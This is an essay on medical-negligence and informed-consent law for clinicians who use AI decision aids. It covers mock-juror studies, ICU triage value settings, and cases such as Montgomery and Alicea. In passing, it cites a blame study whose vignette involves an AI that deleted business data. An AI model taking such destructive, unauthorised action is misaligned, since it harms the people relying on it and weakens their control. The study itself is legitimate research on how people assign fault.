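
*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) sets out when a doctor who follows or rejects AI advice would be liable under existing US law. Its example is a drug for ovarian cancer. *AI on Call* (Dai and Singh, 2021) describes the standard dose in this example as 15 mg per kilogram of body weight every three weeks, and says a non-standard plan might use 75 mg. The cases differ by which dose the AI recommends, whether its advice is right for the patient, and whether the doctor follows it.

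| AI recommends | Advice is | Doctor | Patient gets | Injury? | Doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Correct | Follows | Standard dose | No | No |
| Standard dose | Correct | Rejects | Non-standard dose | Yes | Yes |
| Standard dose | Incorrect | Follows | Standard dose | Yes | No |
| Standard dose | Incorrect | Rejects | Non-standard dose | No | No |
| Non-standard dose | Correct | Follows | Non-standard dose | No | No |
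| Non-standard dose | Correct | Rejects | Standard dose | Yes | No |
| Non-standard dose | Incorrect | Follows | Non-standard dose | Yes | Yes |
| Non-standard dose | Incorrect | Rejects | Standard dose | No | No |

Every row of the table follows from two rules. The patient is harmed only if she gets the wrong dose, and the doctor is liable only if a harmed patient received non-standard care. Once we know which dose the patient got and whether it harmed her, the AI's advice has no further bearing on liability. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) read the analysis the same way in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, although their mock jurors also gave weight to whether the doctor had followed the AI.

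As MedTech Dive notes in its summary of the article, a cautious doctor therefore has a reason to use AI only to confirm what she would have done anyway. Price and colleagues expected the law to change. According to HealthExec, they thought relying on AI would become a defence for non-standard care well before courts held doctors liable for rejecting its advice.

The table works because one dose is correct for the patient and one dose is standard. Neither is true of a value-dependent decision. Here is the same exercise for the bed, with correct survival figures and on the assumption that enough doctors accept each way of choosing:

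| Aid's setting | Aid recommends | Clinician | Bed goes to | Who loses a chance of survival | Breach of the standard of care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years | A | Follows | A | B (35 percentage points) | Probably not |
| Life-years | A | Rejects | B | A (20 percentage points) | Probably not |
| Lives | B | Follows | B | A (20 percentage points) | Probably not |
| Lives | B | Rejects | A | B (35 percentage points) | Probably not |

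This table drops the column for correct advice because there is nothing to put in it. In the cancer example, a doctor who makes the right choice harms nobody, but in the bed example someone loses a chance of survival in every row, so there is always a family with a reason to sue. The last column is an inference from the doctrines above, not settled law.

A family that proved a breach would still have to prove causation, normally by showing that the patient would more likely than not have survived with the bed. If the bed never harms anyone, then of 100 patients like B, 65 would die without it, and it would save 35 of those 65 (54%). Of 100 patients like A, 75 would die without it, and it would save 20 of those 75 (27%). B's family could therefore narrowly prove causation, but A's family could recover damages only in a state that compensates people for a lost chance of survival.

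### Does it matter whose values picked the option?

If breach depends only on whether the chosen option was acceptable, it should not matter whose values guided the choice. Two clinicians might each give the bed to A, one by counting life-years herself and the other by following an aid that mirrors a colleague's values. Their patients would receive the same care, and the same experts could defend both decisions. The standard of care is also objective, which, as Berz explains, spares courts from adjusting it to each defendant's psychology.

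One objection is that the reason courts defer to doctors does not obviously extend to an insurer or a vendor. In a decision that Peters cites, the Arizona Supreme Court explained that doctors, unlike car engineers, may set their own standard because it trusted doctors to put the public's protection before profit. If an insurer had chosen a setting because it leads to fewer scans, a judge might want stronger evidence that doctors would reach the same decision on their own. If they would, the decision would still be acceptable.

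Another objection is that the tests cover more than the final choice. *Jones* protects a doctor who followed one school "in the exercise of his judgment", and section 5 of the restatement refers to care, skill and knowledge. But a clinician who knows the setting, considers both patients and accepts the recommendation has exercised judgment, even if the priorities came from someone else. The argument probably holds for her, but it is weaker when the setting is eccentric, when the clinician doesn't know about it, or when she follows the recommendation without thinking.

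### Settings outside the accepted range

Following an aid is no defence if hardly any doctor would accept the resulting decision. In the ALIGN study, a model set to favour moral desert ranked a thief second for treatment although his injuries were worse. A clinician who did the same would need respected colleagues to testify that this was proper practice, and she would probably struggle to find them.

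In a separate opinion in *Jones*, Justice McDermott wrote that an isolated expert cannot rely on a personal belief when a considerable portion of the medical world is against it. An aid that copies one person is especially exposed to this problem, because a widely respected senior colleague may still hold a view that few others share.

Suppose the colleague gives no weight to anyone over 70. An aid that copied this would recommend A over B, who is 71. Many doctors would agree for other reasons, so a clinician who followed the recommendation would probably not be negligent. If A were instead a 69-year-old who would gain almost nothing from the bed, the aid would still reject B, but few doctors would. The setting is equally eccentric in both cases, but following the aid would probably be negligent only in the second. A hospital could therefore use such a setting for years before a case like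 the second exposed it. A discrimination claim might address the reason for the decision directly, but it would be separate from a negligence claim.

### Not knowing the setting, or not looking at the patient

If a clinician follows the aid without knowing that it counts life-years, A remains an acceptable choice, but she cannot explain why she made it. Berz argues that doctors can act reasonably only if they learn a tool's intended scope, the origin of its data and its limits before they use it. She is writing about diagnostic systems and their accuracy. The case for telling clinicians about a value setting seems at least as strong, because a doctor can check a suspected tumour with a scan or a blood test but cannot use a test to find out that an aid counts life-years. Whether the clinician must then tell the patient depends on the separate duty of informed consent.

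Poor records could make her position worse. English courts may draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep evidence it had a duty to keep. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), an employer had not carried out legally required noise assessments, so the court treated the injured worker's evidence more favourably. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), by contrast, nobody had a duty to keep the missing call log, and the court refused to draw the conclusion the claimant wanted. Berz thinks the same reasoning could apply to AI outputs that a hospital fails to log. If so, a court might be less willing to believe the hospital's account if it cannot show which setting was active on the night of B's death.

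A clinician who doesn't consider the case at all is in a weaker position than one who doesn't know the aid's setting, because she can hardly claim to have followed a school of thought in exercising her judgment. According to Berz, blind reliance may itself be a breach if the output contradicts the clinical signs or has no intelligible rationale.

A clinician who approves a wrong recommendation may not be entirely at fault. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, imagine a clinic that reduces its doctors to checking an AI's output and gives them more patients because checking is quick. Most would probably approve whatever appeared on the screen. They warn that such a doctor becomes a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for a workflow the clinic designed. The clinic's own liability is a separate matter, but the pressure it put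 on the doctor would at least be relevant to what a competent doctor could have done in those circumstances.

B's family would still have to show that her failure to think changed the outcome, which can be hard. In *Bolitho*, a doctor did not come when a nurse called about a two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties, and the boy later suffered a cardiac arrest. The health authority admitted that she should have come. But she testified that she would not have intubated him anyway, and a responsible body of doctors supported that choice, so the family lost.

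If a court followed the same steps here, it would ask what the clinician would have done if she had considered the case properly. If she believes in saving the most lives, she would have given the bed to B, so her inattention deprived B of that chance. If she believes in saving the most life-years, she would have given the bed to A anyway, and B's family would lose the claim. Her values could therefore decide the claim, even though they don't affect whether A was an acceptable choice.

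She would also be the main witness to those values, and she would have an obvious interest in the answer. Her past triage decisions might be better evidence, provided they include cases in which saving lives and saving life-years required choosing different patients.

### Overriding a hospital policy

Now suppose the hospital has adopted the life-years setting as policy. The aid recommends A, but the clinician gives the bed to B because she wants to save the most lives. A dies, and A's family sues her for ignoring the policy.

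Under the restatement, departing from one guideline does not prove negligence without expert support, even if a national body issued the guideline. A hospital's own policy would probably carry less weight. The rule Hall defends applies to "relevant and authoritative" guidelines, and he discusses a court that rejected a set of guidelines because the group that wrote them had moved from disinterested science to protecting its members in litigation. A court could likewise reject a setting that a hospital chose mainly to protect itself.

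English courts expect a doctor who departs from an established protocol to explain why, and they may find a breach if she cannot. If she says that she gave the bed to the patient with more to gain in survival, she has an explanation that many colleagues would accept.

A's family has a better argument, which is that hospitals adopt triage rules partly so that a patient's chance of a bed does not depend on who is on duty. An expert could testify that competent doctors follow such a rule, or ask for an exception, even if they would have written a different one. This argument would be strongest in a pandemic, when many patients compete for the same beds. Hall makes the related point that reputable guidance could be especially useful in crises for which the profession has no established standard.

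A clinician who overrides the policy is probably safer if she records her reasons and, where time allows, consults a colleague. The hospital might still discipline her, but that is not a finding of negligence. A's family would also struggle to prove causation, because A would probably have died even with the bed.

### Must a clinician defer to a better-performing machine?

So far, the clinician has been free to reject the aid because there were two acceptable options. Some scholars think she will lose that freedom where a machine is better than she is. Froomkin and colleagues argued in 2019 that once machines are demonstrably better than clinicians at diagnosis, malpractice law will require their use in some areas of medicine.

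Berz disagrees, arguing that a better average record does not by itself make it negligent to refuse to defer. Good averages can hide poor performance in particular groups, such as people with rare conditions, and she cites a study in which machine-learning models missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. She adds that a system may outperform the average doctor but not the doctor in the case.

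Instead, she would recognise a duty to follow a system's advice only under four conditions:

- The system has regulatory approval.
- A body such as NICE has endorsed it.
- It suits the patient in question.
- The doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why it made the recommendation.

If a system meets these conditions, a doctor who rejects its advice should have a reason more specific than general unease, such as evidence that it performs badly on patients like hers.

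The article appeared in March 2026 and seems to have no published reply yet, but parts of it are open to challenge. Its point about the particular doctor fits badly with an objective standard. Although an outstanding radiologist might fairly say that she outperforms the machine, a weak one cannot ask a court to compare it with her own poor record. The demand for an explanation is also awkward because, as Giorgetti and colleagues point out, explanations of opaque systems are only approximations and sometimes mislead. If the duty depends on them, a doctor could be excused for ignoring a very accurate system with poor explanations, yet bound to follow a worse one with persuasive explanations.

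Her endorsement requirement is easier to defend, because individual doctors can't test these systems themselves and courts already use NICE guidance as evidence. The requirement also makes the duty more predictable, although an endorsement may lag behind the technology.

Courts may soon have to consider these questions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, states that using AI is not yet customary and that failing to use it is not yet negligent. It also cites a September 2026 report that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI use may be a factor.

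In the bed case, a duty to defer to the aid could cover its survival estimates but not its value setting, which has no record of accuracy. If NICE had endorsed the aid and it gave B a 70% chance of survival with the bed, a clinician who put the chance at 50% might need a good reason to trust her own figure. But a clinician who accepts all the aid's estimates and still gives B the bed, against its recommendation, has not rejected anything the aid does better than she does.

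## Whom do jurors blame when a clinician and an AI disagree?

Jurors may not clearly separate an aid's estimates from its value setting. Lay juries typically decide US malpractice trials, and their likely reaction also shapes settlements, which are far more common than trials. Few courts have dealt with medical AI, so researchers ask members of the public to act as jurors in invented cases.

### Missed scans

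Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published an experiment of this kind in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They wrote two cases in which a radiologist missed something on a CT scan and the patient or the family sued. One patient had a brain bleed and suffered irreversible brain damage, and the other had lung cancer and died. The participants were members of the public, 652 for the bleed and 682 for the cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that the team picked cases a real jury could plausibly hear.

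Each participant read one of five versions:

- No AI: the case did not mention AI.
- AI agrees: the AI also found nothing.
- AI agrees, with its error rate: participants also learned the false omission rate, which is the share of scans the AI passes as clear that do contain the abnormality.
- AI disagrees: the AI flagged the abnormality and the radiologist still saw nothing.
- AI disagrees, with its error rate: participants also learned that the false discovery rate was 50%, meaning that half of the scans the AI flags are false alarms.

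The radiologist made the same mistake in all five. Participants then answered one question, which 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* gives as "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" Anyone who answered no sided with the plaintiff, the person suing. The question is about breach, one of the four elements of negligence.

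When the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants sided with the plaintiff in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Both figures were higher than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). Radiologists who contradicted the AI also fared worse than those who had no AI. With roughly 130 participants per version, each percentage could be off by seven or eight points.

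Participants who knew the AI's error rate were more lenient towards a radiologist who had contradicted it. Bernstein suggested to AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, that people engage in "magical thinking about AI" and assume it is more accurate than it is. That may be right, but another possible explanation is that the radiologist deserved more blame, because someone who dismisses a correct warning from the AI has arguably been more careless than someone who never had one. The error rate doesn't clearly excuse the radiologist. If half of the flagged scans are false alarms, the other half do show a bleed, and a 50% chance of a brain bleed is a very good reason to look again. Perhaps participants took the figure to mean that the AI is often wrong.

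### Looking before the AI does

In March 2026 the same group, with Michael Bruno of Penn State and others, published a follow-up in *Nature Health* that used the brain-bleed case. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the scan was meant to help assess a suspected stroke, and after the radiologist missed the bleed, the patient received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse.

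The researchers varied only whether the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, or twice, before and after seeing the AI's result. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 people took part, and nearly 75% found a failure of care after the single reading, compared with 53% after the double reading. The 75% is reassuringly close to the 72.9% from the earlier experiment. The size of the drop is less certain and, if the two groups were about equal in size, could be anywhere from about 11 to 33 percentage points.

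The result is slightly odd, because the radiologist who read the scan twice missed the bleed twice. Participants may have credited the radiologist for forming an independent view, or just for the extra effort, but the study did not explore their reasons. If independence was the reason, a clinician might be safer deciding between A and B before opening the aid, though nobody has tested this for a triage decision.

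Reading everything twice takes time that radiologists may not have. Agreeing with the AI is a quicker way to avoid blame, and Baird thinks radiologists already have a strong incentive to do so, which leaves patients with anxiety and further tests. Bernstein calls this defensive medicine. Radiologists can at least compromise, such as by ordering another scan, but a clinician allocating a single bed can't, so the defensive choice is to do whatever the aid recommends.

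### Following or rejecting treatment advice

In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues tested the ovarian cancer example of Price and colleagues on mock jurors. They recruited a representative sample of 2,000 US adults and kept 1,356 after exclusions, mostly for failed comprehension checks. The AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a non-standard 4,500 mg. The physician followed or rejected the advice, and the patient always came to harm. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

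Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 US adults and 1,358 German adults. They added 248 German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. Higher ratings mean that participants judged the decision more reasonable, and so the risk of liability is lower.

| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
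|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint.)

According to Price and colleagues' legal analysis, only the dose should matter, but the AI's advice mattered more to the US participants. In 2020, physicians scored 1.22 points higher when the AI supported their dose, whether or not it was standard, and 0.68 points higher when they gave the standard dose. In 2023 both effects were smaller, at 0.42 points for the AI's support and 0.29 for the standard dose. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, but the later study also worded its question differently, so the results aren't directly comparable.

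The German physicians were more lenient overall than the US adults. They rated following the AI's advice about equally high whichever dose it recommended, which suggests that expert witnesses may give an AI's recommendation at least as much weight as jurors do. But the physicians all came from academic hospitals and may not resemble court-appointed experts.

For a value-dependent decision, the two rows with the standard dose are the useful comparison, since the care followed accepted practice in both and only the AI's advice differed. US adults in 2023 rated the physician 0.42 points lower for going against the AI. If that carries over to the bed example, a clinician who rejects the aid faces a somewhat higher risk with a jury than one who follows it, even where the standard of care accepts both choices. This is an inference from a rating scale, and the 0.42-point gap can't be converted into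 a number of lost verdicts.

### Sharing out the blame

The experiments on scans and doses measured only how readily people blame the doctor, not whether they would rather blame the hospital or the developer.

Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins and two co-authors addressed this question in a 2025 commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), they cite research in which people consistently saw physicians as most liable, ahead of health care organisations, AI vendors and regulators. They attribute this to people's belief that the human operator controls the technology. One co-author, Shefali Patil, complains in McCombs School of Business' *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* (2025) that doctors must flawlessly interpret technology that "even its creators can't fully explain".

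Other research broadly supports the claim about physicians, with some qualifications. *How, for whom, and in what contexts will artificial intelligence be adopted*, an interview study in pathology, cites a finding that most physicians and most patients hold the physician liable, although physicians are more likely than patients to include vendors and health care organisations. In *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms*, women who had had an abnormal mammogram were more likely than others to hold the hospital or the radiologist accountable for a cancer the AI missed, rather than the developer or everyone together. Dina, Tent and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistance to Autonomy*, cite an experiment in which institutions attracted more blame after AI-related harm unless the clinician had visibly engaged with the AI's output. So a hospital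 can't count on its doctors to take all the blame, especially if they approve recommendations without thinking.

Some people also blame the AI itself, which the law does not allow. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested how people reassign that blame when the AI is excluded (*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 2026). They gave 199 US participants two cases each about generative AI, such as a voice-cloning scam or an AI that deleted business data, and had them divide 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. About 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked participants to divide the fault again without it.

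In a case about a leaked manuscript, three participants initially assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One of them later moved the AI's whole share to the deployer. Another spread it in proportion to the existing shares. The third ended with 25% for the victim, 45% for the user and 30% for the deployer, whose share had therefore fallen. Participants raised the share of the victim, the user or both in 71 of the 97 divisions that had blamed the AI. Some of this is arithmetic, since spreading the AI's share proportionally raises everyone else's. Allowing for that, 26 of 95 divisions still shifted blame to the victim or the user.

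In a hospital, the clinician would be the user and the hospital the deployer. The comparison is loose, because a clinician may have had no say in which aid the hospital installed, and jurors might consider that. Still, it suggests that if jurors blame "the algorithm" for letting B die, some of that blame could fall on the clinician. The chooser and the value source do not appear in these cases.

Something close to a value setting caused a public dispute in 2020. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* recounts how Stanford Medical Center's first plan for distributing Covid-19 vaccines included some administrators and remote workers but only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, many of whom worked on the front lines. The leadership blamed "very complex algorithms", and its apology presented the result as a technical fault, although who should be vaccinated first is largely a question of priorities.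 Some protesters chanted against the algorithm while holding signs saying that they did not trust "them".

### Cases with a right answer

The bleed and the tumour were really there, so an AI that flagged them was correct and a radiologist who saw nothing was wrong. The dosing experiments also fixed whether the AI was right, though less obviously. Because the patient always came to harm, the AI's advice had to be wrong whenever the physician followed it and right whenever the physician rejected it, as Tobia and colleagues acknowledge. The design therefore cannot show whether participants who marked a physician down for rejecting the AI were reacting to the rejection itself or to the rejected advice being correct.

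The bed example has no right answer of this kind, so jurors might more easily forgive a clinician who overrides the aid than one who overrides a correct scan reading. Or they might assume that a computer's recommendation must rest on facts and treat the override as a mistake. There appears to be no published experiment in which jurors were told that someone had set the AI to a particular person's values, so we have no direct evidence either way.

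### An experiment with a value setting

A test could use the bed example with ten groups of mock jurors. All would read the same correct survival figures, learn that the patient who did not get the bed died, and hear an expert for each side. Tobia and colleagues note that their own study lacked such opposing experts.

| Groups | What jurors learn about the aid | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
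| 2 | There is no aid | Gives the bed to A, or to B |
| 4 | It recommended A, or it recommended B | Follows it, or rejects it |
| 4 | The same, and the hospital had set it to copy a senior colleague who counts life-years (if it recommended A) or lives (if it recommended B) | Follows it, or rejects it |

The aid has to recommend A in some groups and B in others because A is 34 and B is 71. If it always recommended A, every clinician who rejected its advice would have let the younger patient die, and the researchers couldn't tell whether jurors blamed the clinician for rejecting the aid or out of sympathy for A. Varying the recommendation lets the researchers compare cases in which the same patient died and only the aid's advice differed.

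The main outcome would be the penalty for rejecting the aid, meaning how many more jurors find a failure of care when the clinician goes against it. If the penalty shrinks once jurors know about the value setting, they had probably mistaken the recommendation for a statement of fact. If it stays the same, they are treating the aid as an authority on values as well. About 400 people per group, or 4,000 in all, would give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point change in the penalty.

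After the verdict, jurors would divide the fault among the clinician, the hospital, the vendor, the senior colleague and the aid itself. Dina and colleagues plan to ask Romanian adults about AI in facial surgery and to let them assign responsibility to unavoidable medical uncertainty. A similar option for the shortage of beds would suit this case, since some jurors may think nobody was at fault. The researchers could then remove the shortage and the aid from the list and ask again, much as Nguyen and colleagues did with the AI, to see whom jurors blame instead.

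A separate experiment should vary only who chose the aid's setting. The clinician would follow the aid, A would get the bed, and jurors would read that the hospital, the vendor or the clinician had chosen the life-years setting. Another group would read that the aid was set to save the most lives but recommended A because it underestimated B's chance of survival. This would show whether jurors treat a chosen priority differently from an error. These features should be varied one at a time. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, a study of an invented legal decision, changed what the AI did, how much authority the human had and how easily the human could intervene all at once, so it could not establish which of them had affected people's judgments.

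## What changes when the values should be the patient's own?

A and B both needed the only free bed, and an aid set to copy either patient's values would presumably have recommended giving that patient the bed. Their values therefore couldn't settle who got it, and somebody else has to choose whose values the aid copies in a decision like this. Under consent law, B could have refused to go on a ventilator, which would have left the bed to A under either setting, but B could not have demanded the bed. In *R (Burke) v General Medical Council* (2005), the Court of Appeal in England confirmed that patients can refuse treatment but cannot require a doctor to provide treatment that the doctor considers clinically inappropriate.

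Most treatment decisions concern only one patient. She should decide whether two more months of life would be worth a drug's side effects, and the law requires her doctor to give her the information she needs. An aid that copies a respected colleague's values could interfere with this, even if nobody objects to those values.

### What a doctor has to tell the patient

*Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., concerned a 19-year-old who became paralysed after back surgery. His surgeon put the risk of paralysis at about 1% but had not mentioned it because he thought it might deter patients from surgery they needed. The court held that a doctor must disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant, including the alternatives and the likely result of doing nothing, even if doctors don't customarily disclose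 it. Roughly half of US states now use a similar test, while the others ask what a reasonable doctor would disclose.

The UK Supreme Court took a similar step in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was small and had diabetes, which meant a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't tell her about this risk because she thought serious harm to the baby was very unlikely, and that women who knew would ask for a caesarean, which she didn't consider in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he has cerebral palsy. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would attach significance to it, or if the doctor should realise that this particular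 patient would. Lady Hale, one of the judges, added that the obstetrician's reason looked less like a medical judgment than a moral preference for vaginal birth. In effect, the obstetrician had applied her own value setting to her patient's decision.

That still left open who decides which alternatives are reasonable. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a cardiologist did not offer an anti-inflammatory drug to Neil McCulloch, a 39-year-old with fluid around his heart, because he was not in pain when she saw him. He died a few days later. His family argued that she should at least have told him about the drug, but they lost because the Supreme Court applied the *Bolam* test to the choice of alternatives. The court gave the example of a condition with ten possible treatments. If a doctor considers only four of them reasonable, and a responsible body of doctors supports her, she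 must tell the patient about all four, including the three she doesn't recommend, but needn't mention the other six.

German law is more specific about such choices. Section 630e of the civil code requires doctors to explain alternatives when several equally indicated and customary methods differ substantially in their burdens, risks or chances of recovery.

### When the aid leaves an option out

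Suppose the man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer was 20% or higher has a risk of 15%. His clinic has set its aid to copy the doctor whose threshold was 10%, so the aid recommends a biopsy, although by his own values he would be better off with monitoring. If the screen shows only the recommendation and his doctor doesn't mention monitoring, he never gets to choose it.

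If specialists regard monitoring as a reasonable option, his doctor has probably breached her duty under both *Canterbury* and *Montgomery*. This is an inference, as no court appears to have applied either case to a value setting. The duty to inform him is hers, so she could not defend herself by saying that the software listed only one option. For the same reason, the setting alone doesn't put her in breach. If her screen shows only "biopsy" but she tells him about monitoring, she has done what the law requires.

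An English doctor might have a defence under *McCulloch*. She could say that she considered monitoring unreasonable for this patient and that responsible colleagues agree. But the Supreme Court described the narrowing of options as an exercise of clinical judgment, and a doctor who never thought about monitoring has not exercised any. A court might also ask why the option was left out. Doctors are well placed to rule out a treatment that doesn't work, but here monitoring was left out because someone else minds a missed cancer more than the patient does. If the professional test protected omissions of that kind, doctors could once again withhold options for the kind of reason the court rejected in *Montgomery*. The court did not have to decide this point in *McCulloch*.

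The patient would also have to prove that he suffered harm, such as an infection from the biopsy, and that he would have avoided it if his doctor had told him about monitoring. Under *Canterbury*, courts ask what a prudent person in his position would have chosen, whereas English courts ask what he would have chosen himself. The American test is therefore harder for a patient with unusual values to meet, even though he has the most to lose from an aid that copies somebody else's values.

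A doctor who explains every reasonable option and its trade-offs probably doesn't also have to reveal whose values the aid copies, because her duty concerns the treatment and its alternatives rather than the origin of her recommendation. A financial interest could change that. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), California's Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose research or financial interests that may affect their judgment. A setting that an insurer chose to save money raises a similar concern, although *Moore* was about the doctor's own interests.

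An aid's output format can also hide options. In the tests for *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, each model had to fill in a form with its main recommendation, the alternatives, the number of options and whether the patient's values had influenced the advice. The sample form had space for two alternatives. A clinic using a similar form would always see some alternatives, but a model that copied the sample closely would leave out the fourth reasonable treatment in the *McCulloch* example.

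### Value-flexible AI

Ethicists were discussing hidden values in medical software well before chatbots could imitate a chosen clinician. In *Computer knows best?* (2019), McDougall used the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. According to *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, Watson ranked treatments by how much they lengthened life, not by how much they improved it. McDougall feared that fixed, hidden value judgments like this would bring back paternalism, this time through software instead of doctors. She proposed "value-flexible" AI, which would rank the options according to each patient's own goals.

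The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied that this criticism confused AI in general with machine learning, overlooked how machine learning could tailor treatment to individuals, and blurred the line between giving advice and making a decision. A system can report which treatment extends life the longest and leave the patient to decide whether that matters most to her. Debrabander and Mertes (2021) later revisited the debate in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*. Di Nucci is right that advice is not a decision, but a patient can depart from advice only if someone tells him what it aims for and what else he could choose, so having the final say over his biopsy did little good for the man with the 15% risk.

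Matching the aid's goal to the patient's values may not be enough either. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* describes a hypothetical cancer patient who prefers more life to more comfort because she wants to see her granddaughter's birth. Her preference therefore depends on whether chemotherapy would keep her alive until then. If the birth is four months away and chemotherapy would probably add only two uncomfortable months, an aid that maximises life-years might still recommend it, even though she would probably die before the birth. Her doctor cannot decide whether to follow a black-box system just by knowing what its developers trained it to maximise. A value-flexible aid would also have to show the estimates behind its advice, so that she and her doctor could check them against her reasons.

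### When the patient cannot decide

An unconscious patient can't weigh her options, so someone else has to apply her values. She may have left an advance directive, a document that records her wishes, appoints an agent to decide for her, or both. If she appointed nobody, a close relative can often decide instead. Either is called a surrogate. Under the standard of substituted judgment, a surrogate tries to decide as the patient would have decided. If nobody knows what she would have decided, the surrogate turns to her best interests. English law starts from best interests, which include the patient's past wishes and values, but a valid advance refusal of treatment is binding.

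Bucilla Stephenson of Georgia signed a directive in 2009, at 89. In it she appointed her granddaughter, Jacqueline Alicea, as her agent and instructed her to follow the document and any other wishes Alicea knew of. Where Alicea didn't know her grandmother's wishes, she was to decide in her best interest, taking into account the personal values she did know. Stephenson also initialled a statement refusing treatment to prolong her life if she had an incurable condition that would soon kill her, or if the burdens of treatment outweighed the benefits. She told Alicea that she didn't want a machine to breathe for her.

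In March 2012 Stephenson entered Doctors Hospital of Augusta with pneumonia, sepsis and kidney failure. *Doctors Hospital of Augusta et al. v. Alicea*, the Georgia Supreme Court opinion by Nahmias (2016), recounts what followed. Because the case had not yet gone to trial, the court had to read the evidence in Alicea's favour. Alicea gave the hospital the directive, ruled out "heroic measures" and told one doctor to call her before anyone intubated her grandmother. Staff put the directive in the wrong part of the medical record. At about 4 a.m. one day, Stephenson was struggling to breathe, and her surgeon, Phillip Catalano, ordered a breathing tube and a ventilator. When a nurse asked whether he wanted to call Alicea first, he said he would tell her later.

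Catalano later explained that the family could always have the tube taken out, but nobody could undo a death. That is a value judgment many people would find reasonable, but it wasn't Stephenson's. She had watched Alicea decide to take her own father off a ventilator and wanted to spare her from doing that again. Alicea now had to choose between removing the tube and agreeing to more surgery. She agreed to the surgery, and her grandmother died ten days after the intubation.

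Alicea sued the surgeon and the hospital for negligence and medical battery, among other things. They claimed immunity under Georgia's Advance Directive for Health Care Act. The Act requires doctors either to comply with an agent's decision or to tell the agent promptly that they are unwilling and help transfer the patient to another provider. It protects those who do either in "good faith reliance" on the agent's decision. The court held that reliance means actually depending on that decision. A doctor who decides for himself has no immunity, even if his choice happens to match what the agent would have wanted. There was ample evidence that Catalano had decided for himself, so the court refused to dismiss the case on this ground. It did not decide whether he had been negligent.

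A doctor who treats a patient without any permission may commit battery, while one who gets permission without explaining enough may face an informed-consent claim. Barnes (2015) dealt with both kinds of claim for Georgia's Court of Appeals in *Doctors Hospital of Augusta, LLC et al. v. Alicea*. Horty Springer's *Doctors Hosp. of Augusta, LLC v. Alicea* (2015) reports that the battery claim could continue but the malpractice claim for lack of informed consent could not. The trial judge had also ruled that Georgia's informed-consent statute doesn't cover intubation, and Alicea did not appeal this.

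If the hospital had used an aid that copied Catalano, and the night staff had followed its advice to intubate instead of calling Alicea, they would have relied on the surgeon's values rather than the agent's decision. The same reasoning would probably deny them immunity.

Families in other states have often struggled to get compensation for unwanted treatment. *Wrongful Living* (Lopez and Vars, 2023) reports that courts have historically rejected claims for prolonging a life against the patient's wishes. That may be changing. A New York appeal court revived a claim over the treatment of Gerald Greenberg, a doctor with advanced Alzheimer's disease, against his living will, according to Compassion & Choices' *For First Time, New York Court Rules Individuals are Entitled to Damages*. The campaign group had filed a brief supporting him. Pope's *Court Cases on Unwanted Medical Treatment* lists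 further cases up to 2025.

Relatives can also override a directive in practice. In Relias Media's *Hospitals Sued for Wrongful Prolongation of Life*, law professor Thaddeus Pope says clinicians generally follow a surrogate who disagrees with the directive, because the surrogate is a human being who is yelling and the directive is "just a document". The article's claim that no surrogate may contradict a directive isn't true everywhere. In Georgia, an agent's decision about life support takes priority over the written instructions unless the directive says otherwise.

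### Predicting what a patient would want

Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, cite evidence that even well-meaning surrogates misrepresent patients' wishes in about a third of cases. Researchers usually measure this by giving a competent person and her surrogate the same hypothetical scenarios and comparing their answers.

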